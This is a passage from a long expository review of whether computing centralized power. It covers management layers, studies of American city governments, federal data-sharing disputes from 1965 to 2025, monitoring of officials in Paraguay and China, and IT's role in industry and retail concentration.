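Pay is part of the evidence on whether middle management split. Yerger and colleagues found that the average manager earned 2.27 times as much as other workers in 2002 and 2.22 times as much in 2020. An average can hide a split if some managers gained about as much as others lost. But Leavitt and Whisler expected large numbers of managers to lose status, which should have lowered the average noticeably.

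Nobody seems to have measured directly whether the line below the top group has hardened. Ewens and Giroud found that companies with more layers promote more people from within and keep them longer, which fits a gradual climb better than a sharp divide between the top group and everyone below. But if companies with fewer layers promote fewer people, further flattening could make the top harder to reach, as Drucker also worried.

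His forecast about managers failed more clearly than any of the others. He predicted that large businesses would cut two thirds of their managers, but the total number of managers in the country rose. That total covers all employers, so he could still have been right about large businesses, but only if other employers had hired managers at an extraordinary rate.

### Recurring errors

ERP and intranets were associated with opposite changes in authority, communication technology with more management layers, and collaboration tools with fewer managers. Most of the forecasters, however, treated computing as one technology with one effect. Such a forecast will be right about some firms and wrong about others, depending on which technologies they buy.

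Forecasters were also far too early about machine reasoning. No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, almost 30 years after the date in the forecast that Leavitt and Whisler had repeated, and Simon's deadline of 1985 passed without machines that could do every job. In the 1980s and 1990s, firms still mostly had programs that stored, sent and added up data. Predictions that failed under those conditions were wrong about the date, but their failure is weak evidence of what firms will do once they have the machines the forecasters imagined.

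Many of the forecasts also took for granted who would control the system. Leavitt and Whisler assumed top managers would, and Drucker assumed firms would organize their information around specialists. But Pinsonneault and Kraemer found that computing was associated with opposite changes in middle management in centralized and decentralized cities. So to predict those changes, a forecaster would probably have needed to know who chose the software and what they wanted from it, as well as what it could do.

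Finally, fewer layers of management do not necessarily give those below more freedom, though many people assumed they did. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies* separates four things that can change independently: the share of employees who are managers, the number of layers, the number of subordinates per manager, and who makes the decisions. For example, two firms of ten people, each with five managers, can still differ in both layers and subordinates per manager. Wulf's evidence suggests that Whisler was often right to read a missing layer as centralization in large firms in the 1990s, but showing this required evidence from meetings and job descriptions.

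## Did computers centralize governments?

Top managers in a firm can usually take back authority whenever they like, but in a government, elections, charters and statutes settle much of who decides what. Governments are therefore a good place to see whether computers change the distribution of power or adapt to it. *Computers and Politics* (Danziger, Dutton and colleagues, 1982) presents the results of a study of American cities that a group at the University of California, Irvine, carried out from 1973 to 1978. Its main finding was that computing tends to strengthen whoever already controls a government, a pattern called reinforcement politics.

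### Who gained in 42 cities

Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The interests served by technological reform*, tested this idea against four rivals:

| Hypothesis | Who gains from computing |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Professional managers at the top of the administration |
| Technocratic politics | Planners and analysts who know how to use the data |
| Old-style politics | The elected mayor and council |
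| Pluralistic politics | All of these groups |
| Reinforcement politics | Whoever already controls the city, which varies between cities |

The researchers chose 42 cities with more than 50,000 people, all of which used computers, that differed in how advanced their computing was and how they organized it. In 1976 six investigators spent an average of three person-weeks in each city, interviewing officials, reading archives and collecting questionnaires. They then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not changed the influence of each kind of official.

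The effects were modest, probably because officials made little use of the data. Many cities had data banks about their population and economy, but any given kind of official generally used them in only about 10% of cities. Officials used records of daily operations, such as spending and staffing, more widely. In about half of the cities, top managers generally used these records to check on departments, make decisions and support their policies.

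The investigators judged that planners had gained influence in 27% of cities, top managers in 27%, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. Only city councils lost influence more often than they gained it (20% against 5%). At least one official gained influence in 54% of cities, at least one lost it in 27%, and about 80% of cities saw any change, so very few cities could have had both a winner and a loser. Yet Kraemer and Dutton defined a power shift as one person's gain at another's expense. The losers may often have been people the investigators did not rate, such as junior staff.

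Kraemer and Dutton found that mayors tended to gain influence in cities with a strong elected mayor, and managers in cities where the council hires a professional to run the administration. In larger cities, where departments had more independence, influence tended to move from the top manager to planners and departments. The totals seem to favor the pluralist hypothesis, since several groups gained, but under that hypothesis planners and mayors should also have gained wherever managers did, and Kraemer and Dutton found no such pattern.

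This evidence has some weaknesses. The investigators visited only once and had to reconstruct earlier changes from interviews and documents. They also knew each city's form of government when they made their ratings, and may have been more inclined to see gains for a mayor they already considered powerful. And the hypothesis is hard to refute if researchers can describe any group that gains as already powerful. Kraemer and Dutton came close to doing this when they explained the planners' gains by the growing importance of planning for federal grants. The comparison between forms of government is more convincing, because a city's charter normally specifies who is supposed to be in charge, whatever effects its computers have.

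An earlier survey suggests how reinforcement works. In 1975, Dutton and Kraemer sent questionnaires to 403 cities and 310 counties, and most replied (*Technology and Urban Management*, 1977). Chief executives were more likely to think that computing had given them control over their subordinates if their government had built its systems to give top managers simple, frequent information, such as comparisons of departments or of planned and actual spending. Such systems were more common where top managers controlled decisions about computing. But the executives were describing their own power, and their subordinates might have disagreed. The later survey of 155 cities avoided this problem by counting middle managers.

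In *The Political Character of Computing Developments* (1981), Kling and Kraemer considered the more hopeful possibility that governments buy computers to improve services and give citizens more choices. They concluded that most computing was aimed at efficiency and at giving top administrators more choices.

### Could computers reform a government?

Many people hoped that computers would change governments whose officials resisted change. Kraemer and King (2003) reviewed 35 years of research in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* and thought these people had misunderstood the motives of top managers, who decide what computers a government buys and how it uses them. These managers usually want more information, more control over resources and better justifications for their decisions, and seldom want to reorganize the government they run.

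In the 1970s, federal, state and local officials tried to coordinate the many agencies that provided welfare services in large cities. They paid for computer systems that would let the agencies share information about clients and needs. Some hoped that shared data would also lead to joint budgets and merged administrations, which earlier reforms had failed to achieve. But the local agencies saw little benefit for themselves, and the project collapsed despite huge investments.

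Financial systems were more successful. They forced reluctant finance directors and department heads to reveal old practices that fell short of professional standards, and helped centralize budgeting and accounting. Kraemer and King thought these systems succeeded because they helped carry out reforms that people already expected of governments and that reformers had demanded since the early 20th century.

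Santa Monica, California, set up a Public Electronic Network that let residents write to officials and hold discussions with one another, from home or from public terminals. The city already had a strong tradition of citizen participation, so Kraemer and King counted the network as another case of reinforcement. It shows that reinforcement need not favor the people at the top if a city's politics favor participation.

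Some technologies clearly centralized a service. *Centralization, Decentralization, and the Role of Information Technology in Managing the Metropolis* (Kraemer and King, 1986) describes how police officers on foot once reported from telephone boxes. Two-way radios and patrol cars let headquarters follow officers and redirect them during a shift. Computerized dispatching then brought long-separate police, fire and ambulance services under one dispatch center in some cities. These changes would be hard to explain by politics alone, because no chief could have directed a hundred officers minute by minute without a radio. But they centralized decisions about which car goes to which address, and a city can do that without changing who sets policing policy.

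Financial systems gave the center broader control. Kraemer and King pointed out that a city's managers could use such a system both to get information and to carry out their decisions. The managers could change every department's balance overnight, for instance by cancelling the money for all unfilled jobs. Department heads also gained, since they could see exactly how much they had left to spend. A department head might therefore have managed the department's budget better while having less say over its size.

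The largest shifts in American city government had causes other than computers. In the early 20th century, before computers existed, reformers responded to corruption by concentrating authority in small councils, mayors and professional managers. In the 1960s, federal antipoverty programs began to reverse the trend by giving money to particular departments and neighborhoods. Cities were buying mainframes at the time, and many people expected these to centralize authority, but it was becoming more dispersed.

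The best evidence against reinforcement comes from a study by Judith Innes, discussed in Kraemer and Dedrick's *Computing and Public Organizations* (1996). Innes examined the data that agencies had to collect for environmental impact assessments and for federal grants to communities. Officials seldom based decisions directly on these data, but citizens could use them to raise issues and take part in planning. Kraemer and Dedrick thought this cast doubt on the older conclusion about elites. In this case, though, the data helped outsiders because rules made agencies collect them. An agency free to choose might have collected something else or kept the results to itself.

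Kraemer and King went further in 2003 and argued that legislation and court rulings are far more powerful ways to reform a government than computing. They cited Jane Fountain, a political scientist who had expected the internet to overwhelm resistance in federal agencies. After studying the agencies, she concluded that even the most innovative uses of the internet left the underlying political relationships intact.

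This literature contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kraemer and Dedrick noted that the same small group of people did much of the research, and that some newer articles merely restated old findings. Most of the fieldwork also predates 1990. Reinforcement is therefore well supported for American local government in the mainframe era, but it is a reasonable guess for other times and places.

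### The National Data Center

While cities were automating their records, the federal government considered combining its own, as *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) recounts. In April 1965 a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended a national data center for researchers. Twenty agencies held more than 600 major sets of data, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what existed. A consultant, Edgar Dunn, and a task force under Carl Kaysen then supported the idea in reports for the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office.

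Congress reacted badly. Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey congressman, held hearings in July 1966, and according to Time magazine he regarded the center as a "computerized fact vampire". He accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers on individuals, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials came under pressure to add more information.

The proposal's supporters replied that statisticians want totals and averages, not information about named people. But Dunn's own report had called linking records the "paramount need". To learn whether job training raises incomes, for example, a researcher must match each trainee's record with the same person's tax record. An investigator could use the same match to look up one trainee. The record linking that Gallagher feared was therefore also what made the center worth building, and only rules about access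 could separate research from looking up individuals.

Dunn later admitted that his brief treatment of privacy had been "a gigantic oversight". The Bureau of the Budget scaled back its plan, promising that the center would hold only summaries and samples. Ruggles argued that a single center might even protect people better where agencies were abusing their files. But in August 1968, Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts had fully explored how to protect privacy, and the government never built it. The dispute contributed to the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies disclose personal records, with many exceptions.

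Opposition to the proposed data center was part of a wider argument over wiretaps, lie detectors and psychological tests. The historian Sarah Igo, cited by History News Network, argued that the center gave people a focus for unease they already felt about computerized data. Its defeat did not stop agencies from matching their files. A 1968 article in Look magazine pointed out that if agencies could do this, the country already had a data center in practice. The files stayed separate mostly because of law, habit and rivalry between agencies.

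### Old rules in new machines

Alan Westin and Michael Baker tested the public's fears in a three-year study for the National Academy of Sciences. For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), their team visited 55 organizations with advanced computer systems, including the Social Security Administration, the Kansas City police and the Bank of America, and surveyed more than 1,500 others.

Westin and Baker found that organizations had generally kept their old rules about collecting and sharing data when they adopted computers. Nor had computers changed whether people could inspect their own files. Almost none of the organizations had merged all their information about individuals, and even the most advanced kept their most sensitive information on paper. Westin and Baker thought exaggerated fears were dangerous, because people who believe they have already lost their privacy may stop defending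 it.

Westin and Baker also found some cause for concern. Computers had greatly expanded the exchange of data between organizations that already shared it, such as police forces, and had made possible some collections too large to manage on paper. Westin and Baker expected sharing to become easier and cheaper during the 1970s, which would make clear legal limits more important. If organizations follow a rule because breaking it is expensive, they may start to break it once that expense disappears.

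Such rules had already changed quickly in Canada. Gellman recalls in *The Social Responsibility of Computer Specialists* that in 1964 the opposition leader asked Prime Minister Lester Pearson whether tax records would use the new Social Insurance Number. "Certainly not", Pearson replied. Within a few years, the law required taxpayers to put the number on their returns, a change that did not depend on a new kind of computer.

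### The 2025 order against information silos

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to remove many of the barriers to sharing records with one another. The executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, told agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, and to rescind guidance that prevented agencies from sharing them. It also called for the federal government to have "unfettered access" to data from state programs that received federal money, including data held by private contractors.

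Several agencies soon shared or demanded data on a large scale. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help immigration authorities use tax records to find people. The authorities later asked for about 1.28 million addresses, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. The Department of Agriculture told states to hand over records of people who received food assistance, and the health department gave immigration authorities data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

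States, unions and advocacy groups sued, with mixed results:

- **Social Security records.** A judge in Maryland restricted access by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the team access while the case continued. In January 2026 the government told the court that members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.
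- **Medicaid.** In August 2025 a judge in California barred immigration authorities from using data from the states that had sued. In December he allowed them to use basic details such as addresses, but not the rest.
- **Food assistance.** In October 2025 another judge in California stopped the Department of Agriculture from withholding money from the suing states because they had refused to hand over their records.
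- **Tax records.** One judge in Washington refused to block the IRS agreement in May 2025. In November another suspended the sharing of addresses, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law on the confidentiality of tax returns.

Agencies had been able to match records for decades, so none of this required a technical breakthrough. A president who wanted the data joined had taken office, and which data he could join depended on how judges read statutes, some of them from the 1970s. This fits the view that law and politics matter more than computers, although cheap computing made the order much easier to carry out than it would have been with 30,000 tapes.

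Joining files also centralizes power in a way that the studies of cities did not measure. An immigration official who wants an address from the IRS needs the agency's consent. If the official can look it up directly, the IRS loses a chance to refuse, even though its managers keep the same rank and budget. The demand for food-assistance records would also have reduced the states' ability to refuse the federal government.

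### Watching local officials

Central governments also use computers to check on their own staff. The best evidence on how this affects delegation comes from a field experiment in Paraguay, published as *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (Dal Bó, Finan, Li and Schechter, 2021). The agriculture ministry employed agents to visit and advise farmers, but it could not easily know whether the agents in remote areas were working. It began giving them phones that reported their location to their supervisors.

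Before a lottery decided which agents would get phones, the researchers asked the local supervisors which agents should get them first. The phones led agents to visit more farmers, and the effect was larger for the agents the supervisors had picked. So the supervisors knew something useful about their staff that the ministry did not.

The value of this knowledge depends on the number of phones. Suppose an office has ten agents. A phone would lead five of them to make four more visits each per month, and the other five to make one more each. If the ministry hands out five phones at random, it can expect 12.5 more visits a month. A supervisor who knows which agents would respond most can give them the phones and get 20. With ten phones, every agent gets one, so the total is 25 and the supervisor's knowledge adds nothing.

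Dal Bó and colleagues found that the case for letting supervisors choose depended on the scale of the program and on how well the ministry could use its own data to predict who would respond. Local knowledge can therefore be a good reason to delegate during a small trial but a poor one later. The experiment shows who would have made better choices about the phones, but not whether the ministry went on to delegate more or fewer of its other decisions.

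In China, local officials had been reporting false figures. City governments ran the stations that measured air pollution, and their superiors judged them partly on the results. As part of its "war on pollution", the central government automated the stations and had them send their readings straight to the center.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) examined the change. Cities automated on different dates, and the study made 654 comparisons of reports just before and just after a switch. Reported PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air is very unlikely to have become that much dirtier on the day each station changed its equipment, so the earlier figures must have been too low. Poorer cities and more polluted cities had understated their pollution the most. After the switch, people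 also searched online more often for masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had misled the public as well as Beijing.

This is stronger evidence of a technological effect than anything from the American cities, because the timing separates the monitors' effect from most other causes. But the monitors had this effect because the central government wanted accurate figures and took control of the data. A government that preferred flattering figures could have bought the same equipment and left local officials in charge of it. Automation also didn't end cheating. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into monitors to filter the air, and a court later convicted them.

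The study also doesn't show whether Beijing made more decisions itself once the monitors gave it better information. Pollution is a result, so by Prendergast's reasoning a government that can measure it accurately has less need to tell a city which factories to inspect. But it could also use the readings to intervene more often.

### From front-line officials to system designers

In all these cases, officials still made the decisions. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described what happens when the software makes them. They published their argument in 2002 as *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. "Street-level bureaucrats" was the political scientist Michael Lipsky's name for the police officers, teachers and welfare workers who deal with the public and have to use their own judgement about how rules apply. Bovens and Zouridis thought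 that large agencies with many similar cases were moving through three stages:

| Stage | What the front-line official does | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Meets the citizen and decides the case | The official |
| Screen-level | Enters the case into a program that guides or limits the decision | The official, within narrower limits |
| System-level | Answers questions and handles complaints, while software decides | Those who design the system |

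Their main examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Suppose students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and one student lives in a flat above the parents' garage. An official who meets the student can decide whether this counts. A computer needs a definition, so a designer might program it to compare the student's address with the parents' address in the population register. The student gets the smaller grant, as does everyone else whose address matches their parents'. The designer's choice settles thousands of cases that officials would once have decided one at a time, though the designer may regard it as a technical detail.

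Replacing thousands of choices with one looks like extreme centralization, but Simon's definition depends on the level at which people decide, and the designer may rank well below the head of the agency. Top managers may not even know that anyone made a choice. The technocratic hypothesis, which did poorly in the 42 cities, may therefore be more plausible where software makes the final decision. The Irvine group looked for technicians who gained influence over other officials, so it would probably have missed a programmer who determined who got a grant without ever attending a meeting.

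Bovens and Zouridis worried mainly about the rule of law. Citizens can appeal against an official's decision in their own case, but legislators and judges seldom examine the definitions inside a program. They wanted outsiders to be able to inspect those definitions and officials to be able to depart from them when the result would be unfair. But moving discretion away from front-line officials can also protect citizens, because software treats like cases alike and isn't influenced by bribes or personal dislike.

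The argument applies best to agencies that make huge numbers of decisions from a few recorded facts. Bovens and Zouridis did not expect it to hold in the same way for teachers or police officers, whose work is harder to reduce to rules. The argument also depends on how legislators word the law. A law that grants benefits by age and income is easy to program. If it instead grants them to people in "serious need", someone has to judge each case, unless the agency replaces that phrase with a formula.

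## Did computing concentrate industries in fewer firms?

A firm that uses its computers badly can lose customers to another firm, whereas a government department may lose influence but rarely loses its work to a rival department. Computers may therefore change which firms exist as well as who decides inside them. Malone and colleagues had expected cheaper coordination to make firms buy more from outside suppliers. If they were right, firms should have become smaller as they computerized, since a car maker that stops producing its own headlights, for example, needs fewer workers.

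### Smaller firms at first

Malone helped to test this himself. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues, 1991) found that after American industries invested in information technology (IT), the average size of their firms fell. The effect was strongest two to three years after the investment. The 1994 journal version, with the same title, used four measures of size, including employees and sales per firm. It linked the result to a wider shift of American business towards smaller firms since 1975.

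The delay makes it less likely that firms bought computers because they had already shrunk. But foreign competition might have led firms both to buy computers and to close factories, and this is hard to rule out with data on whole industries.

Average firm size is also a poor measure of concentration. Suppose an industry has ten firms with 100 workers each. Later it has four firms with 200 workers each and sixteen with 25. Average firm size has fallen from 100 workers to 60, but the four largest firms now employ 67% of the industry's workers, up from 40%.

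Even if firms buy more from outside, they may have only a few suppliers to buy from. If three car makers stop making headlights and all buy them from one specialist, each car maker becomes smaller, but headlight production goes from three firms to one. Malone and colleagues could therefore have been right that firms would buy more from outside, even as the economy became more concentrated.

### Why software favors large firms

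By 2020 economists were more worried about large firms than small ones. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), the economist James Bessen estimated that proprietary IT, meaning systems that a firm builds or orders for its own use, accounted for most of the rise in industry concentration. He also found that the top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately from these systems.

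Most of this software has little to do with the big technology companies. *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen, 2021) reports that firms spent $234 billion in 2019 on custom software and software for their own use, nearly as much as they invested in industrial equipment other than IT. Only about 4% of software developers worked in the industries people think of as Big Tech.

Software favors large firms because it costs a lot to write and very little to copy. Suppose a stock-control system costs a retail chain $10 million a year to develop and maintain, plus $2,000 a year to run in each shop, and saves each shop $12,000 a year in wasted stock. The chain comes out ahead only if it has more than 1,000 shops.

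| Shops in the chain | Development cost per shop | Total cost per shop | Gain or loss per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $102,000 | −$90,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| 5,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |

The chain with 100 shops is better off without the system, while the chain with 5,000 shops gains $40 million a year. The larger chain can use the money to cut prices or open more shops, and each new shop lowers the cost per shop further.

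The small chain does better if a software company writes the system once and rents it out for $5,000 per shop. Every shop then gains $5,000 after running costs, whether it belongs to a large chain or stands alone. The largest chain would still gain $3,000 more per shop by writing its own system, but its advantage over the small chain is much smaller than before. Software's effect on concentration therefore depends partly on whether firms can rent it, although the company that rents it out may itself become dominant.

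### More sales than staff

Three decades later, Brynjolfsson found nearly the opposite of his earlier result. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used confidential census data on about 5,000 American firms. Firms that spent more on IT had higher sales and larger market shares. They also had more sites, in more places and more industries, as one would expect if software lets a firm copy the practices of its best branch to others. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, developed a digital system once and installed it in 4,000 pharmacies.

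In a summary of their research covering 2004 to 2013, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang report that each additional $60 of IT spending per worker went with about two more employees and $1 million more revenue per firm. For a firm with 1,000 workers, that would mean spending $60,000 to gain $1 million in sales. That gain seems too large to come from computers alone. Some of it may reflect well-run firms that were growing anyway and also spent more on IT.

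Revenue gains were larger for larger firms, and for the smallest firms they could have been due to chance. Firms that spent 10% more on IT per worker also spent about a 1% smaller share of their revenue on wages, for example 19.8% instead of 20%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern "scale without mass" because sales grow much faster than staff.

In 2023, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang linked IT to greater concentration in both employment and sales. In a revision with a fourth author, Georgios Petropoulos, they describe the effects on employment as "smaller and more ambiguous", while the result for sales has held up better.

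To test whether IT causes growth, the second study uses the same instrument as Bessen, the share of an industry's workers who sit down at work. People in sedentary jobs are more likely to use computers, so industries with many such jobs tend to adopt IT earlier, for reasons unrelated to how concentrated they are. The method fails if desk-based industries became concentrated for reasons other than IT. This happened in banking, where American banks merged and expanded after governments lifted restrictions on banking across state lines. Both studies share this weakness, so the second is only partly independent support for the first.

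The 1994 and 2023 results conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the average firm in an industry and the second is about firms that spent more on IT than others. The mix of industries changed too. In slides from July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that between 1977 and 2013 the average firm shrank in manufacturing but grew in retail, wholesale and services. IT spending grew especially fast in those three sectors and in finance. Firms also used different technology, and a system that helps a factory order parts from a supplier may well have the opposite effect on firm size from one that runs 4,000 identical shops.

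### Superstar firms

Concentration has also risen in industries without a well-known giant. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines 676 American industries from 1982 to 2012, using an economic census that covers sectors with about 80% of employment. On average, the largest firms' share of sales rose, and by more than their share of employment. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the increase in the top four firms' share at five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s.

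Autor and colleagues use "superstar" for a highly productive firm that takes a large share of its market. They suggest that such firms grew partly because buyers became better at comparing sellers. Suppose two shops in different towns sell the same camera, one for $300 and the other for $290. Before the internet, each shop would have kept most of its local customers, who never learned the other price. Once customers can look up both prices, most buy from the cheaper shop. This is the kind of electronic market Malone and colleagues had in mind, but here it helps one seller win most of the business.

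The largest firms also became more specialized. In 1982 the leading firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries on average, and by 2012 that had fallen to fewer than nine. Manufacturing industries that became more concentrated also bought more of their materials and parts from other firms. Both changes fit the 1987 forecast, and suggest that large firms did fewer kinds of work but gained a bigger share of the market for the work they still did.

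The growth of superstar firms can lower workers' share of an industry's output even if no firm changes the share it pays in wages. Suppose one firm pays out 70% of the value it produces as wages and a more productive rival pays out 50%. If each produces half of the industry's output, workers receive 60% of the total. If the rival's portion grows to three quarters, workers receive 55%. Autor and colleagues found that most of the fall in the labor share came from this kind of shift between firms.

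Other economists blame weaker enforcement of competition law. Autor and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators had been tougher on large firms, and because the industries that became more concentrated had faster growth in productivity and innovation. But they admit that their evidence for a technological cause is not definitive. They also leave open the more worrying possibility that a firm wins its market by being better and then uses its position to keep competitors out. A study of how firms became large would miss this, because the harm comes after they have grown.

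### American retail

The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% now, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. This is probably an average across types of shop, since Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang give a similar figure for the average retail industry. Small firms lost most of what the chains gained. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017.

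Walmart was one of the first retailers to expand using its own computer systems. In 1987 it began linking every store to headquarters through what was then the largest private satellite network in the country, so headquarters could see sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system was producing restocking orders for each store and sharing sales data with suppliers. Walmart could use the same system in every new store, while a retailer with one shop would have had to pay for a whole system itself.

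The best data on how chains grew come from Smith and Ocampo (2022), in *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration*, who used census records of nearly all American shops from 1992 to 2012. They measured concentration separately for products such as groceries and toys, because a store like Walmart competes with several kinds of shop at once. Their measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the chance that two dollars picked at random from all spending on a product went to the same firm. Nationally, this chance rose from 1.3% to 4.3%.

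Chains expanding into new areas explain 89% of the national increase in concentration. Fewer than 350 firms, each with shops in at least 50 local areas, raised their share of national sales from 34% to 58%, while their average share within a local area barely changed, from 3.2% to 3.4%. This pattern fits the idea that they were copying a system that already worked, though that system may not have depended on computers. Some chains also grew by buying others, and cheaper imports may have helped those that could order in bulk.

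National concentration can rise while customers get more choice. Suppose ten towns each have one hardware shop, all with different owners and equal sales. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales in each. The top four firms' share of national sales rises from 40% to 65%, but each town now has two shops instead of one.

Several studies have found that outside retail, national concentration in the United States rose while local concentration fell. Retail seems to be an exception. Smith and Ocampo found that local retail concentration rose too, from 6.4% to 8.6% on the same measure, with increases in 72% of local areas. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues had estimated a large fall in local retail concentration, but they used a private dataset that counts restaurants as retailers and in which the sales of individual shops are hard to estimate. The census data Smith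 and Ocampo used are more reliable on this point.

Local figures are mostly the better guide to the effect on prices, because people buy groceries near home. Smith and Ocampo estimate that local concentration explains a quarter to a third of the rise in retailers' gross margins, the gap between what they pay for goods and what they charge. National figures are more useful for seeing who makes the decisions. In the hardware example, customers have gained a choice of shop, but decisions about half of the trade have moved from local owners to a chain, as in the invented grocery example.

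### A century of rising concentration

Concentration was rising long before firms had computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann collected tax statistics on all American corporations from 1918 to 2018 for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2022). The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. The share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

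These shares are not comparable with the shares of the top four firms. In a country with a million corporations, the largest 1% would be 10,000 firms, which may compete fiercely with one another. The measure could also rise just because many tiny firms opened, which would put more firms in the top 1%. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by looking only at the largest 10% of corporations, and found the same trend.

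Concentration rose most before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, as mass production spread, and after the 1970s in services, retail and wholesale, as those sectors computerized. It generally rose more where firms invested more in research and IT. But Kwon and colleagues combined research and IT investment in one measure, so the link over the whole century cannot be attributed to computers alone.

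They think the common cause is economies of scale, meaning that larger firms can produce each unit more cheaply. Computers were probably a new source of these economies for shops and offices, as the assembly line had been for factories. But a firm can also copy itself without much computing. Concentration in the restaurant industry, for example, began to rise around the 1960s, when large chains appeared, and a chain can copy a menu and a training manual almost as easily as a program.

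The century of data also weakens two rival explanations. Foreign trade grew quickly only from about the 1970s, too late to explain the earlier rise in manufacturing concentration. Concentration kept rising under both strict and lenient competition policy, and Kwon and colleagues found no clear relationship between concentration and the number of cases the Justice Department brought. Competition policy could still matter a great deal in particular markets, which their data do not cover.

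This history makes Bessen's estimate harder to interpret. Even if proprietary software accounts for most of the recent rise in concentration, industries might have become more concentrated without it, because firms could have found another way to grow large. There is fairly good evidence that IT helped large firms grow, but much weaker evidence that they would have stayed small without it.

### Do firms that use AI gain market share?

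Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to strengthen these trends. If AI lets a headquarters collect and use what only local managers used to know, central ownership becomes more profitable, so they predict larger firms and more concentrated industries.

Their evidence, published in September 2025, came mostly from earlier kinds of IT. They listed whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated as a question for further research. They also noted that the ten largest American companies made up about 38% of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and several of those companies sell AI or the equipment to run it, so their rise is weak evidence about whether a retailer or an insurer that adopts AI takes customers from one that doesn't.

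Comparing the market shares of firms that do and do not use AI would be misleading, because large firms can more easily afford to try it first. Researchers would need to follow similar firms before and after they adopt AI. They would also need to separate firms that build their own systems from those that rent a model available to anyone, since the stock-control example suggests that only firms that build their own gain much advantage from their size.

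The choice of measure will matter even more for AI than it did for earlier software. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Altman's prediction that AI will make possible one-person companies worth a billion dollars. The closest test they mention is a small online shop that the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run in 2025, which failed to make a profit. If billion-dollar one-person companies appear, measuring firms by employees would show business moving to the smallest possible firms, while measuring them by sales could show a few firms taking over their industries.

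## Did ownership of computing itself stay concentrated?

A firm can use AI without owning the model or the computers that run it. In the 1960s many people expected all computing to work this way. Computers were too expensive for most organizations, but engineers were developing time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine at once from distant terminals. A few companies could therefore own the computers and sell access to them by wire. The trade magazine Computers and Automation printed an article called *Computer Power: A Public Utility?* in 1959, and Time later predicted "a sort of public utility of information".

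### The computer utility

In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964), who taught at MIT, compared computing with electricity because people can use both for almost anything. At the time, three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions on a large computer. He expected "information utilities" to process payments, tailor insurance policies and run stock exchanges, and thought that by 2000 they might be as common as telephone service.

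Greenberger had two reasons to expect few owners. Computation can't be stored, so a utility must own enough machines for its busiest hour. It would also need a huge supervisory program, and competitors would waste money writing their own. The cost of laying wires also limited competition among electricity companies, but information utilities could use existing telephone lines. Greenberger thought that the costs of machines and software might justify a regulated monopoly. Without one, he expected "one or two firms of giant proportions" to dominate the industry.

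In 1967, Drucker also compared the computer to a central power station, in remarks reproduced in *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016). But he thought the power station was "not where the money is". Most of the money in electricity had come from the appliances and motors it made possible. If computing worked the same way, a few companies could own the machines without collecting most of the profits.

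### Grosch's law

The main economic argument for large machines was Grosch's law, named after the computer scientist Herbert Grosch. It holds that, for the technology of a given time, a computer's power rises with the square of its price. A machine that costs ten times as much does a hundred times the work, so each calculation costs a tenth as much.

Suppose a $100,000 computer provides one unit of power, and an organization has $1 million to spend:

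| Purchase | Power of each machine | Total power | Cost per unit of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten machines at $100,000 | 1 | 10 | $100,000 |
| Two machines at $500,000 | 25 | 50 | $20,000 |
| One machine at $1 million | 100 | 100 | $10,000 |

Splitting the budget among ten departments would lose 90% of the computing power. Sharing one large machine also used up some of its power, because it had to keep switching between users. *An Analysis of Computer Decentralization* (d'Oliveira, 1977) cites an estimate that sharing would take up about 65% of the hardware costs of one large time-sharing system. But even if users got only 35 of the large machine's 100 units of computing power, they would still have more than three times the 10 units that ten small machines would provide.

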